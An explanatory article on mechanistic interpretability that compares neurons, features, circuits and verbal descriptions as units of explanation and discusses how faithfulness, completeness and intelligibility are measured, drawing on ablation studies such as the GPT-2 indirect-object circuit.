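# Choosing the unit of explanation in interpretability: neurons, features, circuits or words, and what each costs in faithfulness

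## What is being explained, and in what units

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. For a language model, the input is text and the output is a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Engineers design the training procedure, but they do not write the rules the trained network follows, and nobody can read those rules directly from its billions of numbers. Anyone explaining the network has to choose parts of it to reason about. The kind of part an explanation names is its unit of explanation, which can be a neuron, a learned feature, a circuit, or a sentence in plain language. Easy-to-read units often leave out or misstate part of what the network computes, so the choice of unit affects how far anyone should trust the explanation.

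### Activations, layers and neurons

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main parts. Attention heads move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the list at each position separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream, so the list at any depth equals the token's original list plus everything the earlier attention heads and MLPs have added. An activation is the list of numbers the network holds at one layer and one position while it processes an input. Activations vary with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

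An MLP multiplies its input list by a table of weights to get a much longer list, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number in that list separately, and multiplies the result by a second table to return to the original length. The classic nonlinear function, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero. A neuron is one coordinate of the activations inside a layer, though most researchers who study neurons mean the coordinates of the longer middle list. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 14,336 of these in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in all.

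### Why one neuron responds to several things

A neuron is easy to explain when it stands for one concept. Some do, particularly in vision models, where researchers have found neurons that detect curves. But a single neuron in a language model may fire on city names, date formats and programming-language tokens, an illustration from *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. One early count, cited in the LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even the neurons most salient for a given concept also respond to others, though often at different strengths.

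For example, suppose a network has three neurons and represents "the text is French" as the direction (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) and "the text is legal" as (2/3, −1/3, −2/3). To measure how strongly the network represents either property, we multiply each neuron's activation by the matching number in that property's direction and add the results.

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | French read-out | Legal read-out |
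|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French recipe | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| English contract | 2 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| French contract | 4 | 1 | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| French contract, neuron 1 set to zero | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Neuron 1 has the value 2 for both the recipe and the English contract, so its activation alone isn't enough to distinguish them. The weighted sums separate the two concepts perfectly. The last row shows an ablation, which replaces a part's activation with zero, an average or a value from another input to see what changes. Ablating neuron 1 to remove the French also damages the legal content.

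Three dimensions have room for only three directions at right angles to each other. A fourth direction must overlap with at least one of them by 0.58 or more, where 1 means identical. In 10,000 dimensions, the unavoidable overlap for one extra direction falls to 0.01, and the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In superposition, a network uses these directions to represent more concepts than it has dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that some neurons must then help represent more than one concept, because there are fewer neurons than concepts.

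The standard demonstration is *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which trained tiny networks to pass five features of an artificial input through two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbours in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so reading one feature also picks up about 31% of each neighbour. This interference does little harm if the neighbours are nearly always absent, and the nonlinear function can filter out some of what remains.

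It is less certain that superposition explains polysemanticity in real language models. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". In the table above, the two concepts do not line up with the three neurons they share, even though there are enough neurons for both. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat superposition as a hypothesis and cite work from 2024 in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though the network had enough neurons for every feature. Nick Cammarata argued in 2026 that much polysemanticity is only apparent, because a neuron's assorted triggers often turn out to be generalisations of related patterns. If he is right, neurons are a better unit of explanation than is commonly thought.

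### Four kinds of unit

Neurons are already part of the model, so a researcher can list them all and ablate them one by one without first training anything to find them.

From here on, a feature is a direction in activation space taken to stand for one concept, like the French direction in the example. Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few active features out of a large learned dictionary. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list four things the word can mean in the literature (a neuron, a direction, a dictionary element, a node in a circuit) and attribute the confusion to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Barez and colleagues add the useful condition that changing a feature should change the behaviour that goes with its concept, so a direction that merely correlates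 with French text would not qualify.

A circuit is a small set of a model's parts, and the connections among them, that researchers think produces a given behaviour. If a feature represents "plural subject", a circuit might show how that information moves from the noun to the position where the model predicts the verb. The parts can be attention heads, whole MLPs, neurons or features, so researchers who explain a behaviour with a circuit must still choose which kinds of parts to use.

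A description in words can be a label that a person or language model writes for a neuron or feature after looking at the texts that activate it, or a passage that a trained model produces directly from an activation. Most people would ask for an explanation in words, but using words means assuming that what the network computes has a name. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable piece of information that need not have a natural human description, and a network may use some concepts that have none.

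### Three choices inside "granularity"

Researchers often say that one unit is more fine-grained than another. The phrase covers three separate choices.

One choice is the size of the part. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, has a setting for this. It can score the importance of each attention head and MLP as a whole or, with more compute, of every MLP neuron and every channel of a head. Large parts are few and quick to search, but they can be too large to explain anything. Replacing a whole layer's activations with those from a different input makes the model produce exactly the output it would have given for that input. All the information passes through the layer, so the experiment reveals nothing about how the model uses it.

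Units of explanation also differ in the coordinate system used to define them. A neuron and a feature are the same size, one number per position, but they point in different directions. Inside an MLP, there is some reason to treat the neuron axes as special, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis, because one could rotate all its axes, undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and have an identical model in which every coordinate meant something different. The drawback of leaving the neuron axes is that there are infinitely many possible directions, so a training procedure has to choose among them.

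The last is how many parts the explanation keeps. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that repeatedly matter together. One group of six, spread over six layers, makes the model follow the article "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. They silenced all but ten of the 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers, keeping the six and four others that matter for a large share of all prompts. The predictions hardly changed, with a median KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) of 0.053. Silencing just the six raised it to 4.99. Researchers partly decide how many neurons to keep. With groups of up to 128 neurons, Shilov and colleagues could account for at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with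 3% for a random baseline. With groups of up to 16, they could do so on 6.7%.

Comparisons are easier to interpret when these choices are kept separate. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) mainly varies the coordinates. It compares an MLP cut down to its most active neurons with transcoders, small networks trained to imitate an MLP using a few active features. With a light trained correction, the neurons kept the model's predictions closer to the original than the transcoders did, but the transcoders rebuilt the MLP's output more accurately and were better at picking out narrow concepts such as particular word pairs. In the late layers of several models, over half of all feature activations came from features that closely matched a single neuron, so the change of coordinates made little difference for those features.

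### Faithful, complete, intelligible

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. Completeness is how much of the computation behind a behaviour the explanation covers. Intelligibility is how well a person can understand the explanation and use it to predict or judge the model.

Llama-3.1-8B has about eight billion weights, and processing one token takes roughly one multiplication per weight. A log of every multiplication would be entirely faithful and complete, but checking it at one line per second would take about 250 years, and the reader would probably still not know why the model produced the word it did.

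The explanation "the model refused because the request was toxic" is easy to understand and to predict from, but it may be false. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, use refusal as their opening example and point out that a model might instead refuse because the request mentions a particular demographic group. On a test set where toxic requests usually mention such groups, both explanations predict the same refusals. They predict different responses to a polite question about a minority, and someone relying on the wrong explanation would be misled there.

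An explanation can also be true but leave out most of what matters. In the "an" group of six neurons, keeping only one neuron, in layer 14, preserves most of the behaviour. The mean KL divergence is 0.68, against 4.56 with all six removed. Yet removing that neuron and keeping the other five makes almost no difference, because they can compensate. "This neuron promotes vowel words after *an*" is therefore a fair statement about the model, but someone who relied on it would wrongly expect deleting the neuron to remove the behaviour.

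### Why researchers disagree about the unit

Mueller and colleagues organised their survey of the field by the units that studies use. They call these units causal mediators, meaning parts of a network through which the input affects the output. To test a mediator, a researcher changes its activation and measures how much the output changes. They say a good mediator should make up little of the network (sparsity), hold across many inputs (generality), account for the behaviour in question and little else (selectivity), and stay faithful to the model. For explanations meant for people, they add human understandability, which they concede is the hardest criterion to measure. They also require the causes to be "non-trivial", which in effect rules out a log of every multiplication as an explanation.

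No unit in the survey does well on every criterion. Layers and neurons are parts of the model, so Mueller and colleagues count them as faithful by definition, but both are hard to interpret. Directions are more selective and easier to understand, but the weights that define them, like the 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 above, come from a separate training process, which can pick up concepts the model does not have.

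How much each failing matters depends on the job, and much of the argument over units is between people with different jobs. Mueller and colleagues distinguish between explaining a behaviour, checking an existing hypothesis, and finding where to edit a model. An engineer who only wants to edit a model can work with a whole layer without understanding it, but that wouldn't help someone who has to explain why the model refused a request.

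Some of the disagreement is about facts. The survey, accepted in September 2025, reports that SAE features give a better trade-off between sparsity and faithfulness than neurons, citing a 2025 study by Samuel Marks and colleagues. A few months later, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used that study's subject–verb agreement test and found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. They concluded that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. The survey's ranking of the two units now looks unsettled at best.

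People also disagree about what an explanation is for. Joshi and colleagues separate the claim that a model really has a feature from the claim that the feature is useful for prediction or control. Evidence that a feature is useful is often mistaken for evidence that the model really has it, and several incompatible explanations can fit the same experiments. Someone who wants to find the model's true parts will care whether two training runs of an SAE find the same features, but someone who wants a working monitor may not.

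Choosing the wrong unit can invalidate the analysis that depends on it. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) says that analyses which start from incorrect assumptions about a network's basic units "will be doomed", and proposes vectors that combine an item with the role it plays as an alternative unit. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, suggest treating the unit as a hypothesis to test, citing an example from neuroscience. Researchers could still read out what task an animal was doing from its prefrontal cortex after excluding every neuron that was individually selective for the task. A study of only the selective neurons would have missed this. So a researcher who finds a neuron for some concept should check whether the rest of the population carries the computation too, and one who finds a population-wide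 pattern should check whether a few neurons would be enough.

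## Measuring how faithful and complete an explanation is

Researchers can measure whether a few parts of a network are enough to produce a behaviour, and whether the rest of the network could produce it without them. Both measurements use ablation experiments that work the same way for neurons, features and attention heads, so most comparisons between units rely on them.

### Two scores from four runs

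The researcher first picks a behaviour and a number, m, that measures it. For subject–verb agreement, m could be how much higher the model scores "are" than "is" after "The parents". These scores are logits, the raw outputs that the model converts into probabilities. If one word's logit is 3 higher than another's, the model gives that word about 20 times the probability.

The researcher then averages m over a set of inputs under four conditions:

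- m(M): the whole model, untouched
- m(0): the model with every candidate part ablated
- m(C): the model with everything outside the explanation ablated
- m(C̄): the model with only the explanation ablated

The scores, in the form that Arora and colleagues use, are:

Faithfulness = (m(C) − m(0)) / (m(M) − m(0))

Completeness score = (m(C̄) − m(0)) / (m(M) − m(0))

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4.0, and ablating everything brings it down to 0.5. The explanation alone gives 3.5, and the rest of the model alone gives 1.5. Faithfulness is 3.0/3.5, or 0.86. The completeness score is 1.0/3.5, or 0.29, which means the parts that the explanation leaves out can still produce 29% of the behaviour. Confusingly, a lower completeness score means a more complete explanation, so a perfect explanation would score 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness.

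The two scores add up to 1.14. If every part contributed separately to m, they would add up to exactly 1, so the excess means some of the behaviour can come from either set of parts. A sum below 1 would mean some of the behaviour requires both sets together.

### What to put in place of an ablated part

Suppose a neuron takes the value 10 when the subject is plural and 12 when it is singular. Zero ablation sets the neuron to 0, which removes the information about number but also removes a baseline of about 10 that later layers receive on every sentence and may depend on. Mean ablation sets it to 11, its average over a reference set of sentences, which removes the information but keeps the baseline. Resample ablation copies the neuron's value from another input. If the original subject is plural and the other input's subject is singular, the neuron is set to 12, which gives later layers wrong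 information about number rather than removing it.

The choice of replacement values also affects the baseline, m(0). If every replacement value comes from a sentence with the opposite answer, ablating everything makes the model give that answer, so m(0) might be −4.0 instead of 0.5. An explanation that still gave 3.5 would then score 7.5/8.0, or 0.94, instead of 0.86.

Mean and resample ablation remove only what varies across the reference inputs, so the choice of inputs partly defines the behaviour under study. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries useful information only about token positions. Resample ablation leaves this information intact, because positions are the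 same for every input, so the connection seems unnecessary. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the circuit must include the connection. Earlier researchers had concluded that three automated circuit-finding methods fell short on networks like this one, but they had compared circuits found by resampling with a "true" circuit that assumed zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used the same type of ablation for both, and had all three methods ablate connections, every method found the true circuit exactly.

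A stricter test, causal scrubbing, replaces each activation with one from an input that the explanation treats as equivalent, then checks whether the behaviour survives. The full version follows every path from input to output separately. The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, so researchers often use methods that need less compute. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean ablation and argues that pushing a network into unnatural states should hurt performance far more often than it helps. That is a reasonable general rule, but it has exceptions, including in the best-known circuit in a language model.

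### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences that mention two people and stop just before naming the one who receives something. For example, after "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave a drink to", the next word should be the indirect object, "Mary". The model gives the correct name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of such sentences, and the logit difference averages 3.56.

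Their circuit has 26 attention heads, with three main groups that each carry out one step. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) move this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes later heads attend less to "John". Name mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Other heads support these steps, and a few negative name movers make the right answer less likely, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident.

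To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over sentences that had three unrelated names in place of the original two. The logit difference fell by 0.46, to about 3.10, or 87% of the original. They divided by the full model's score without subtracting an ablated baseline, so the 87% differs slightly from faithfulness as defined above. In the worked example, skipping the subtraction would give 0.875 instead of 0.86. They also left all the MLPs running, and the model can't do the task when every MLP after the first is ablated. Strictly, then, the 87% is the score for 26 heads plus a dozen MLPs that the circuit doesn't explain.

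Their experiments also showed why faithfulness should be paired with another score. When they ablated all the name movers together, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because backup heads that normally do something else took over the copying. Hu and colleagues compare this kind of self-repair to findings in zebra finches, where briefly silencing a song region stops the singing, but a permanent lesion disrupts singing only temporarily. In both cases, the experiment measures the combined effect of removing a part and the system's response to its removal.

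Wang and colleagues therefore used a more demanding definition of completeness than the formula above. For any subset of the circuit's heads, removing that subset from the circuit and removing it from the full model should leave about the same logit difference. If a model has two identical pathways and either one is enough, a circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful but incomplete, because removing that pathway leaves nothing in the circuit while the full model still works. Their circuit did well when they removed random subsets or whole groups of heads, but when they searched for the worst subset, they found a discrepancy of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the circuit's entire effect.

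They also scored a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit, so it would have been chosen on faithfulness alone. But it was the worse explanation, because removing random subsets of heads quickly showed that it was incomplete.

Their remaining criterion was minimality, meaning that the explanation includes nothing it doesn't need. Because of backups, removing one head often changes nothing, so for each head they looked for a set of other heads whose removal made that head matter. Every head passed, but some contributed as little as 1% of the original logit difference.

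The circuit also helped Wang and colleagues predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, it should make more mistakes when both names are repeated. Adding a sentence that repeats the other name, such as "Mary had a good day", raised the rate at which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%. Adding another mention of the subject instead lowered it to 0.4%. They admit that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit, but it checks the explanation on sentences that were not used to find it.

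### How far the scores move with the method

Miller and colleagues re-scored the same circuit with small changes to the procedure, such as ablating connections instead of whole heads. Ablating a head alters what every later part receives, while ablating a connection alters only what one part receives from another. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of connections but tested it by ablating heads.

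| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of heads | Much higher |
| Use resample instead of mean ablation | Lower, though not clearly so when ablating connections |
| Ablate at every token position, not only those the circuit leaves out | Lower |
| Compute the mean from more sentences | Higher |
| Test only sentences that mention the subject first | Higher |
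| Take a percentage for each sentence, then average | Much higher |

The version closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed, which ablated connections at specific token positions, gave a median score well over 100%. A score above 100% means that the ablated parts were suppressing the behaviour, so an explanation that leaves them out misses part of how the model works.

The order of averaging matters because a sentence's percentage can become very large when the model's logit difference is close to zero. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 1 and 7, and the circuit's are 2 and 5. The circuit's average is 3.5 and the model's is 4, which gives 88%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 200% and 71%, which average 136%. Miller and colleagues found single sentences with scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

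Errors on different inputs can also cancel in an average. In the worked example at the start of this section, the explanation alone gave an average of 3.5. It could have given 3.5 on every input, or 6.5 on half of them and 0.5 on the other half, overshooting badly on the first half and doing nothing on the second. Faithfulness is 0.86 in both cases. For the indirect-object circuit, faithfulness across the middle half of the sentences spanned up to 50 percentage points, so a report should include the spread and the worst cases alongside the mean.

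Miller and colleagues also compared seven published circuit studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. They don't recommend a single procedure, because the right one depends on the research question. For example, zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the circuit to include the components that make the model predict a name at all, while mean ablation suits one who only wants to explain which name it predicts. I'd add that two scores are comparable only if they were measured with the same procedure, which is rarely true across papers.

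### Statistical tests

A score from a few hundred prompts is an estimate, and until recently most papers reported it without error bars. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turned the usual criteria into significance tests. For equivalence, the circuit and the full model should each outscore the other on about half the inputs. For independence, the model's performance without the circuit should be statistically independent of its original performance. For minimality, removing any connection from the circuit should affect performance more than removing a connection added at random.

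Two circuits that researchers had built into tiny networks by hand passed all three tests. The indirect-object circuit failed all three, and Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of its connections with little effect. This is consistent with the minimality result of Wang and colleagues, who tested heads rather than connections, because a head can be necessary even when some of its connections are not. The circuit was still significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections.

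Passing these strict tests is weaker evidence than failing them. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when no difference is detected, which is more likely with less data, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a bad circuit would pass. They also found that ablating the indirect-object circuit with values from altered sentences hurt the model more than ablating everything did. Ablating everything therefore does not always give the worst performance, so a completeness score that uses it as the baseline can fall below zero.

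*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) adds error bars to faithfulness scores. For a score between 0 and 1, a standard bound guarantees that n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) random tests are enough to estimate the average to within ε with probability 1 − δ. Estimating faithfulness to within 0.05 with 95% confidence therefore takes 738 tests. This bound assumes that n was fixed in advance, but in practice people check the results as they arrive and stop when they like them. Asiaee uses intervals that stay valid however often one checks. A version that adapts to the data's variance needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests than the simple version.

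Asiaee ran the model on altered sentences and restored the chosen heads' original activations. On the indirect-object task, 102 tests were enough to certify that a 13-head circuit recovers at least 90% of the behaviour, and a circuit of just three name mover heads needed 110. The name movers' output already contains the answer, but earlier heads compute it, so I don't think the three heads explain the task. Asiaee also clips each score to between 0 and 1, which hides the overshooting that worried Miller and colleagues, and says that a tight interval doesn't show that the metric is the right one.

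Another uncertainty is whether the same method would find the same circuit again. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) measures this by redrawing the data, repeating the search and computing the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 connections that share 80 have an index of 80/120, or 0.67. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces a search method that finds more stable circuits than a popular one, with about the same faithfulness. So two methods can be equally faithful even if the circuits one finds depend much more on which sentences were sampled.

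Researchers are starting to build stability into the search for circuits. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports circuits for image classes that overlapped by more than 95% across 40 random seeds, even for the least stable classes. *CIRCUS* (2026) repeats the search under many reasonable settings and classifies connections as core, contingent or noise by how often they remain in the circuit. So far it has done this only for short factual prompts in models with one to two billion parameters.

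A circuit's stability on one kind of sentence is weak evidence of its stability on others. In one set of results from *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a GPT-2 circuit found on two-person indirect-object sentences scored 0.07 on that kind of sentence, −0.41 when the sentences had filler text, and −0.62 when they had a third person. Because the circuit was already poor on its own kind of sentence, these results are not clear evidence that a good circuit fails to transfer.

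### Reconstruction scores

Features and text descriptions come from methods that rebuild activations, so researchers can also score them without picking a behaviour. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) compares the rebuilt activations with the originals:

FVE = 1 − (sum of squared reconstruction errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average activation)

An FVE of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no improvement on always guessing the average. The same formula can test a description in words if a second model turns the words back into an activation.

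Fraction of variance explained (FVE) counts all variation equally, whether or not the model uses it. Suppose activations vary along two directions, with a variance of 99 along the first and 1 along the second, and the model's answer depends only on the second. A reconstruction that keeps the first direction and drops the second has an FVE of 0.99 but loses all the information the answer depends on.

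Loss recovered addresses this by putting the rebuilt activations back into the model and measuring how well it predicts text. Loss is the average penalty for giving low probability to the token that actually comes next. The formula has the same shape as faithfulness:

Loss recovered = (loss with the layer ablated − loss with the reconstruction) / (loss with the layer ablated − original loss)

If the original loss is 3.0, ablating the layer raises it to 8.0, and the reconstruction gives 3.25, then loss recovered is 4.75/5.0, or 95%. Yet the rise of 0.25 means that the model now typically assigns the right token only 78% of the probability it did before. The score is high because ablating the whole layer raises the loss so much. A reader therefore also needs the raw losses, and results on the particular behaviour, which might be too rare to noticeably affect an average over ordinary text.

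Neither score shows that the features are the right ones. Joshi and colleagues point out that a set of features can have a low reconstruction error without being the only set that works. The neurons themselves have an FVE of exactly 1, and so does any rotation of them.

The error term, which is what the features fail to reconstruct, also makes it harder to judge how faithful a feature circuit is. If a circuit includes error terms, its faithfulness score partly reflects computation that nobody has interpreted. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, the source of the subject–verb test, therefore reports results with and without error terms. It also measures faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards.

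### When changing a direction misleads

All these scores compare outputs, or activations at one place in the model. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call matching outputs behavioural faithfulness. Explanatory faithfulness also requires the explanation's intermediate steps to match the model's. An explanation can be behaviourally faithful even if it reaches the model's outputs through different steps.

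*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that activation patching along a direction can produce the right output by the wrong route. In this experiment, the researcher runs the model on one input but changes its activation to match another input's along the chosen direction. Even if the output changes as expected, this doesn't establish that the model stores the information there.

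The smallest example is a network that copies its input to its output through three hidden units. Units 1 and 3 each hold the input, and unit 2 is always zero. The output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3, so unit 1 has no effect on it.

| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, with unit 3 patched from input 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
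| Input 1, patched along the direction (1, 1, 0) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

In the last row, the patch adds 2 to each of units 1 and 2, raising their sum from 1 to 5. Unit 1 carries the information about the input, and unit 2 influences the output. Together they look exactly like the real pathway through unit 3, even though the network never uses unit 2 in normal operation.

Makelov and colleagues then found what they considered the same thing in GPT-2 small. They trained a direction in the layer 8 MLP to carry the order of the two names in the indirect-object task, although Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributes little. Patching the direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the entire MLP raised it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching a direction in the residual stream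 reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, enough to reverse the model's preference on average, and the reduction was still 127.5% after the same removal.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" because they see these as ordinary facts about how networks spread information across units. When they applied the removal test to unit 3 in the small network, which everyone agrees is the real pathway, the unit kept only 20% of its effect. The test is therefore not much use, because it can reject a correct explanation.

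Wu and colleagues got that 20% because they did not rescale what was left of the direction to length 1, which the patching formula of Makelov and colleagues requires. With rescaling, both unit 3 and the misleading direction keep their full effect. The removal test can't tell them apart in this network with or without rescaling, so the reply is right about the toy example, but the reason it gives is not quite correct.

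The reply's other main objection is that the score, the logit difference, can change a lot without changing the model's answer. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues read as a failure to find anything. If the model gives one name a probability of 0.505 and the patch lowers it to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by 50% but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection and argued that behaviours often depend on several parts, so three parts with effects of this size would together change the answer.

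The two groups agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and also found the name-order information in the residual stream, where patching changed the answer about 70% of the time. They found hardly any in the MLP. The most useful way to judge a claim about a direction is probably to compare the effect of patching it with the effect of patching the whole component. If replacing all of an MLP's activations does nothing, a large effect from one direction inside it isn't enough evidence that the direction is part of the model's mechanism.

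### Why faithfulness cannot choose the unit

If the explanation is the whole model, nothing lies outside it to ablate, so m(C) equals m(M) and faithfulness is exactly 1. Ablating the explanation means ablating everything, so the completeness score is exactly 0. Every unit can therefore reach perfect scores if the explanation includes enough of it, whether the units are neurons, attention heads and MLPs, or features together with their error terms.

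Researchers therefore compare units at a fixed size, or test how far an explanation can shrink before its faithfulness drops. Barez and colleagues report that circuits typically account for 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, and are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review by statisticians, finds no consensus on how to assess whether an explanation is complete or minimal.

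Faithfulness is not a safe guide even when size is fixed. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares pairs of circuits of equal size from the same automated method. In 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit that scored as more faithful, measured by KL divergence under resample ablation, performed worse on held-out tests. Equal counts also don't make explanations in different units comparable. A reader may understand a list of 100 features at a glance and get nothing from a list of 100 neurons, or the reverse, and neither formula accounts for this difference.

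## Measuring whether people understand an explanation

Researchers compute faithfulness and completeness by running the model, but measuring intelligibility requires human participants. Researchers give them an explanation and a task that should be easier for someone who understands the explanation, then count the correct answers. Each common task tests something slightly different.

| Task | What a good score shows | What it leaves open |
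|---|---|---|
| Pick which of two images activates a unit more | People see a pattern in the unit's top images and recognise it in a new one | Whether that pattern causes the activation |
| Predict which change to an input affects a unit more | People have some idea of the cause | Whether the unit matters to the model's output |
| Predict the model's output | People can anticipate the model | Whether the explanation helped, unless others try without it |
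| Decide whether an output is right, or which model is better | People can make a decision with the explanation | Whether they know how the model works |
| Rate how clear or convincing an explanation is | People feel that they understand | Whether they do |

Guessing between two options gives 50% accuracy. If participants know the answer on a share k of trials and guess on the rest, their accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2, so an accuracy of 80% means they knew the answer 60% of the time. People may also beat chance using common sense alone, so a study needs a comparison group that does the same task without the explanation.

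### Recognising what activates a unit

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) designed the image-picking task for GoogLeNet, an image classifier. GoogLeNet is a convolutional network, so it applies each pattern detector at every position in the image. The neurons that share a detector form a channel, and a unit in this study is a channel's average activation.

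In each trial, participants saw images that strongly activate a unit and images that activate it least, then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. Some participants saw ordinary photographs as reference images. Others saw synthetic images, which an algorithm makes by repeatedly adjusting pixels to raise the unit's activation. Researchers had widely used synthetic images to explain vision models, and Borowski and colleagues included photographs only as a baseline.

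In the first experiment, ten participants were right 92% of the time with photographs, 82% with synthetic images, and close to 50% without any reference images. A second experiment, with 23 participants, found no significant difference between lay people and people who knew about these networks. With one reference image, accuracy fell to 73% for a photograph and about 65% for a synthetic image. So the format of an explanation can matter a lot even when the unit stays the same, and a study that compares two units should show both in the same format.

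This version of the task is as easy as possible, because the two new photographs come from opposite extremes of the unit's activation range. Suppose a unit responds strongly to dogs and half as strongly to cars. Its top images would all be dogs, and participants could score 100% without learning that the unit also responds to cars.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel ran the same kind of task in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), testing more than 1,900 crowd workers on 767 units from nine models. They expected larger models to be easier to understand, since a model with more units has less need for superposition. But with photographs, workers were about 80% accurate on all nine models, which ranged from 6.8 million parameters (GoogLeNet) to 89 million, and they did slightly worse on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet. The paper also warns that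 performance "breaks down dramatically" on harder versions of the task, which use less extreme images, so the 80% is better read as an upper limit on how well people understood these units.

### Predicting the effect of a change

Photographs of dogs' eyes usually show the rest of the face too. Someone who sees nine that activate a unit can therefore recognise a tenth without knowing whether the unit responds to the eye or the face. Someone who labels a unit from its top images has the same problem.

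In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested whether people know what causes a unit to activate. They made two copies of photographs that strongly activate a unit, placing a square over the part of the image where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants chose the copy that would activate the unit more. They split the 323 crowd workers into five groups. One group saw no reference images, and the others saw photographs, synthetic images, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred except for the most important patch.

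The group without reference images was right 60% of the time, perhaps because people assumed that covering the main object would matter more. The four groups with reference images were right 66% to 68% of the time. After correcting for guessing, accuracy was 20% without reference images and about a third with them. Two of the researchers took the same test and scored 62% without reference images and 68% to 73% with them, so expertise did not help much.

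Reference images added about seven percentage points here, compared with more than forty for photographs in the first image-picking experiment. The studies used different participants and units, but a gap that large suggests people can often recognise what goes with a unit's activation without knowing what causes it. Editing a model, or predicting how it will behave on unusual inputs, requires knowing the cause.

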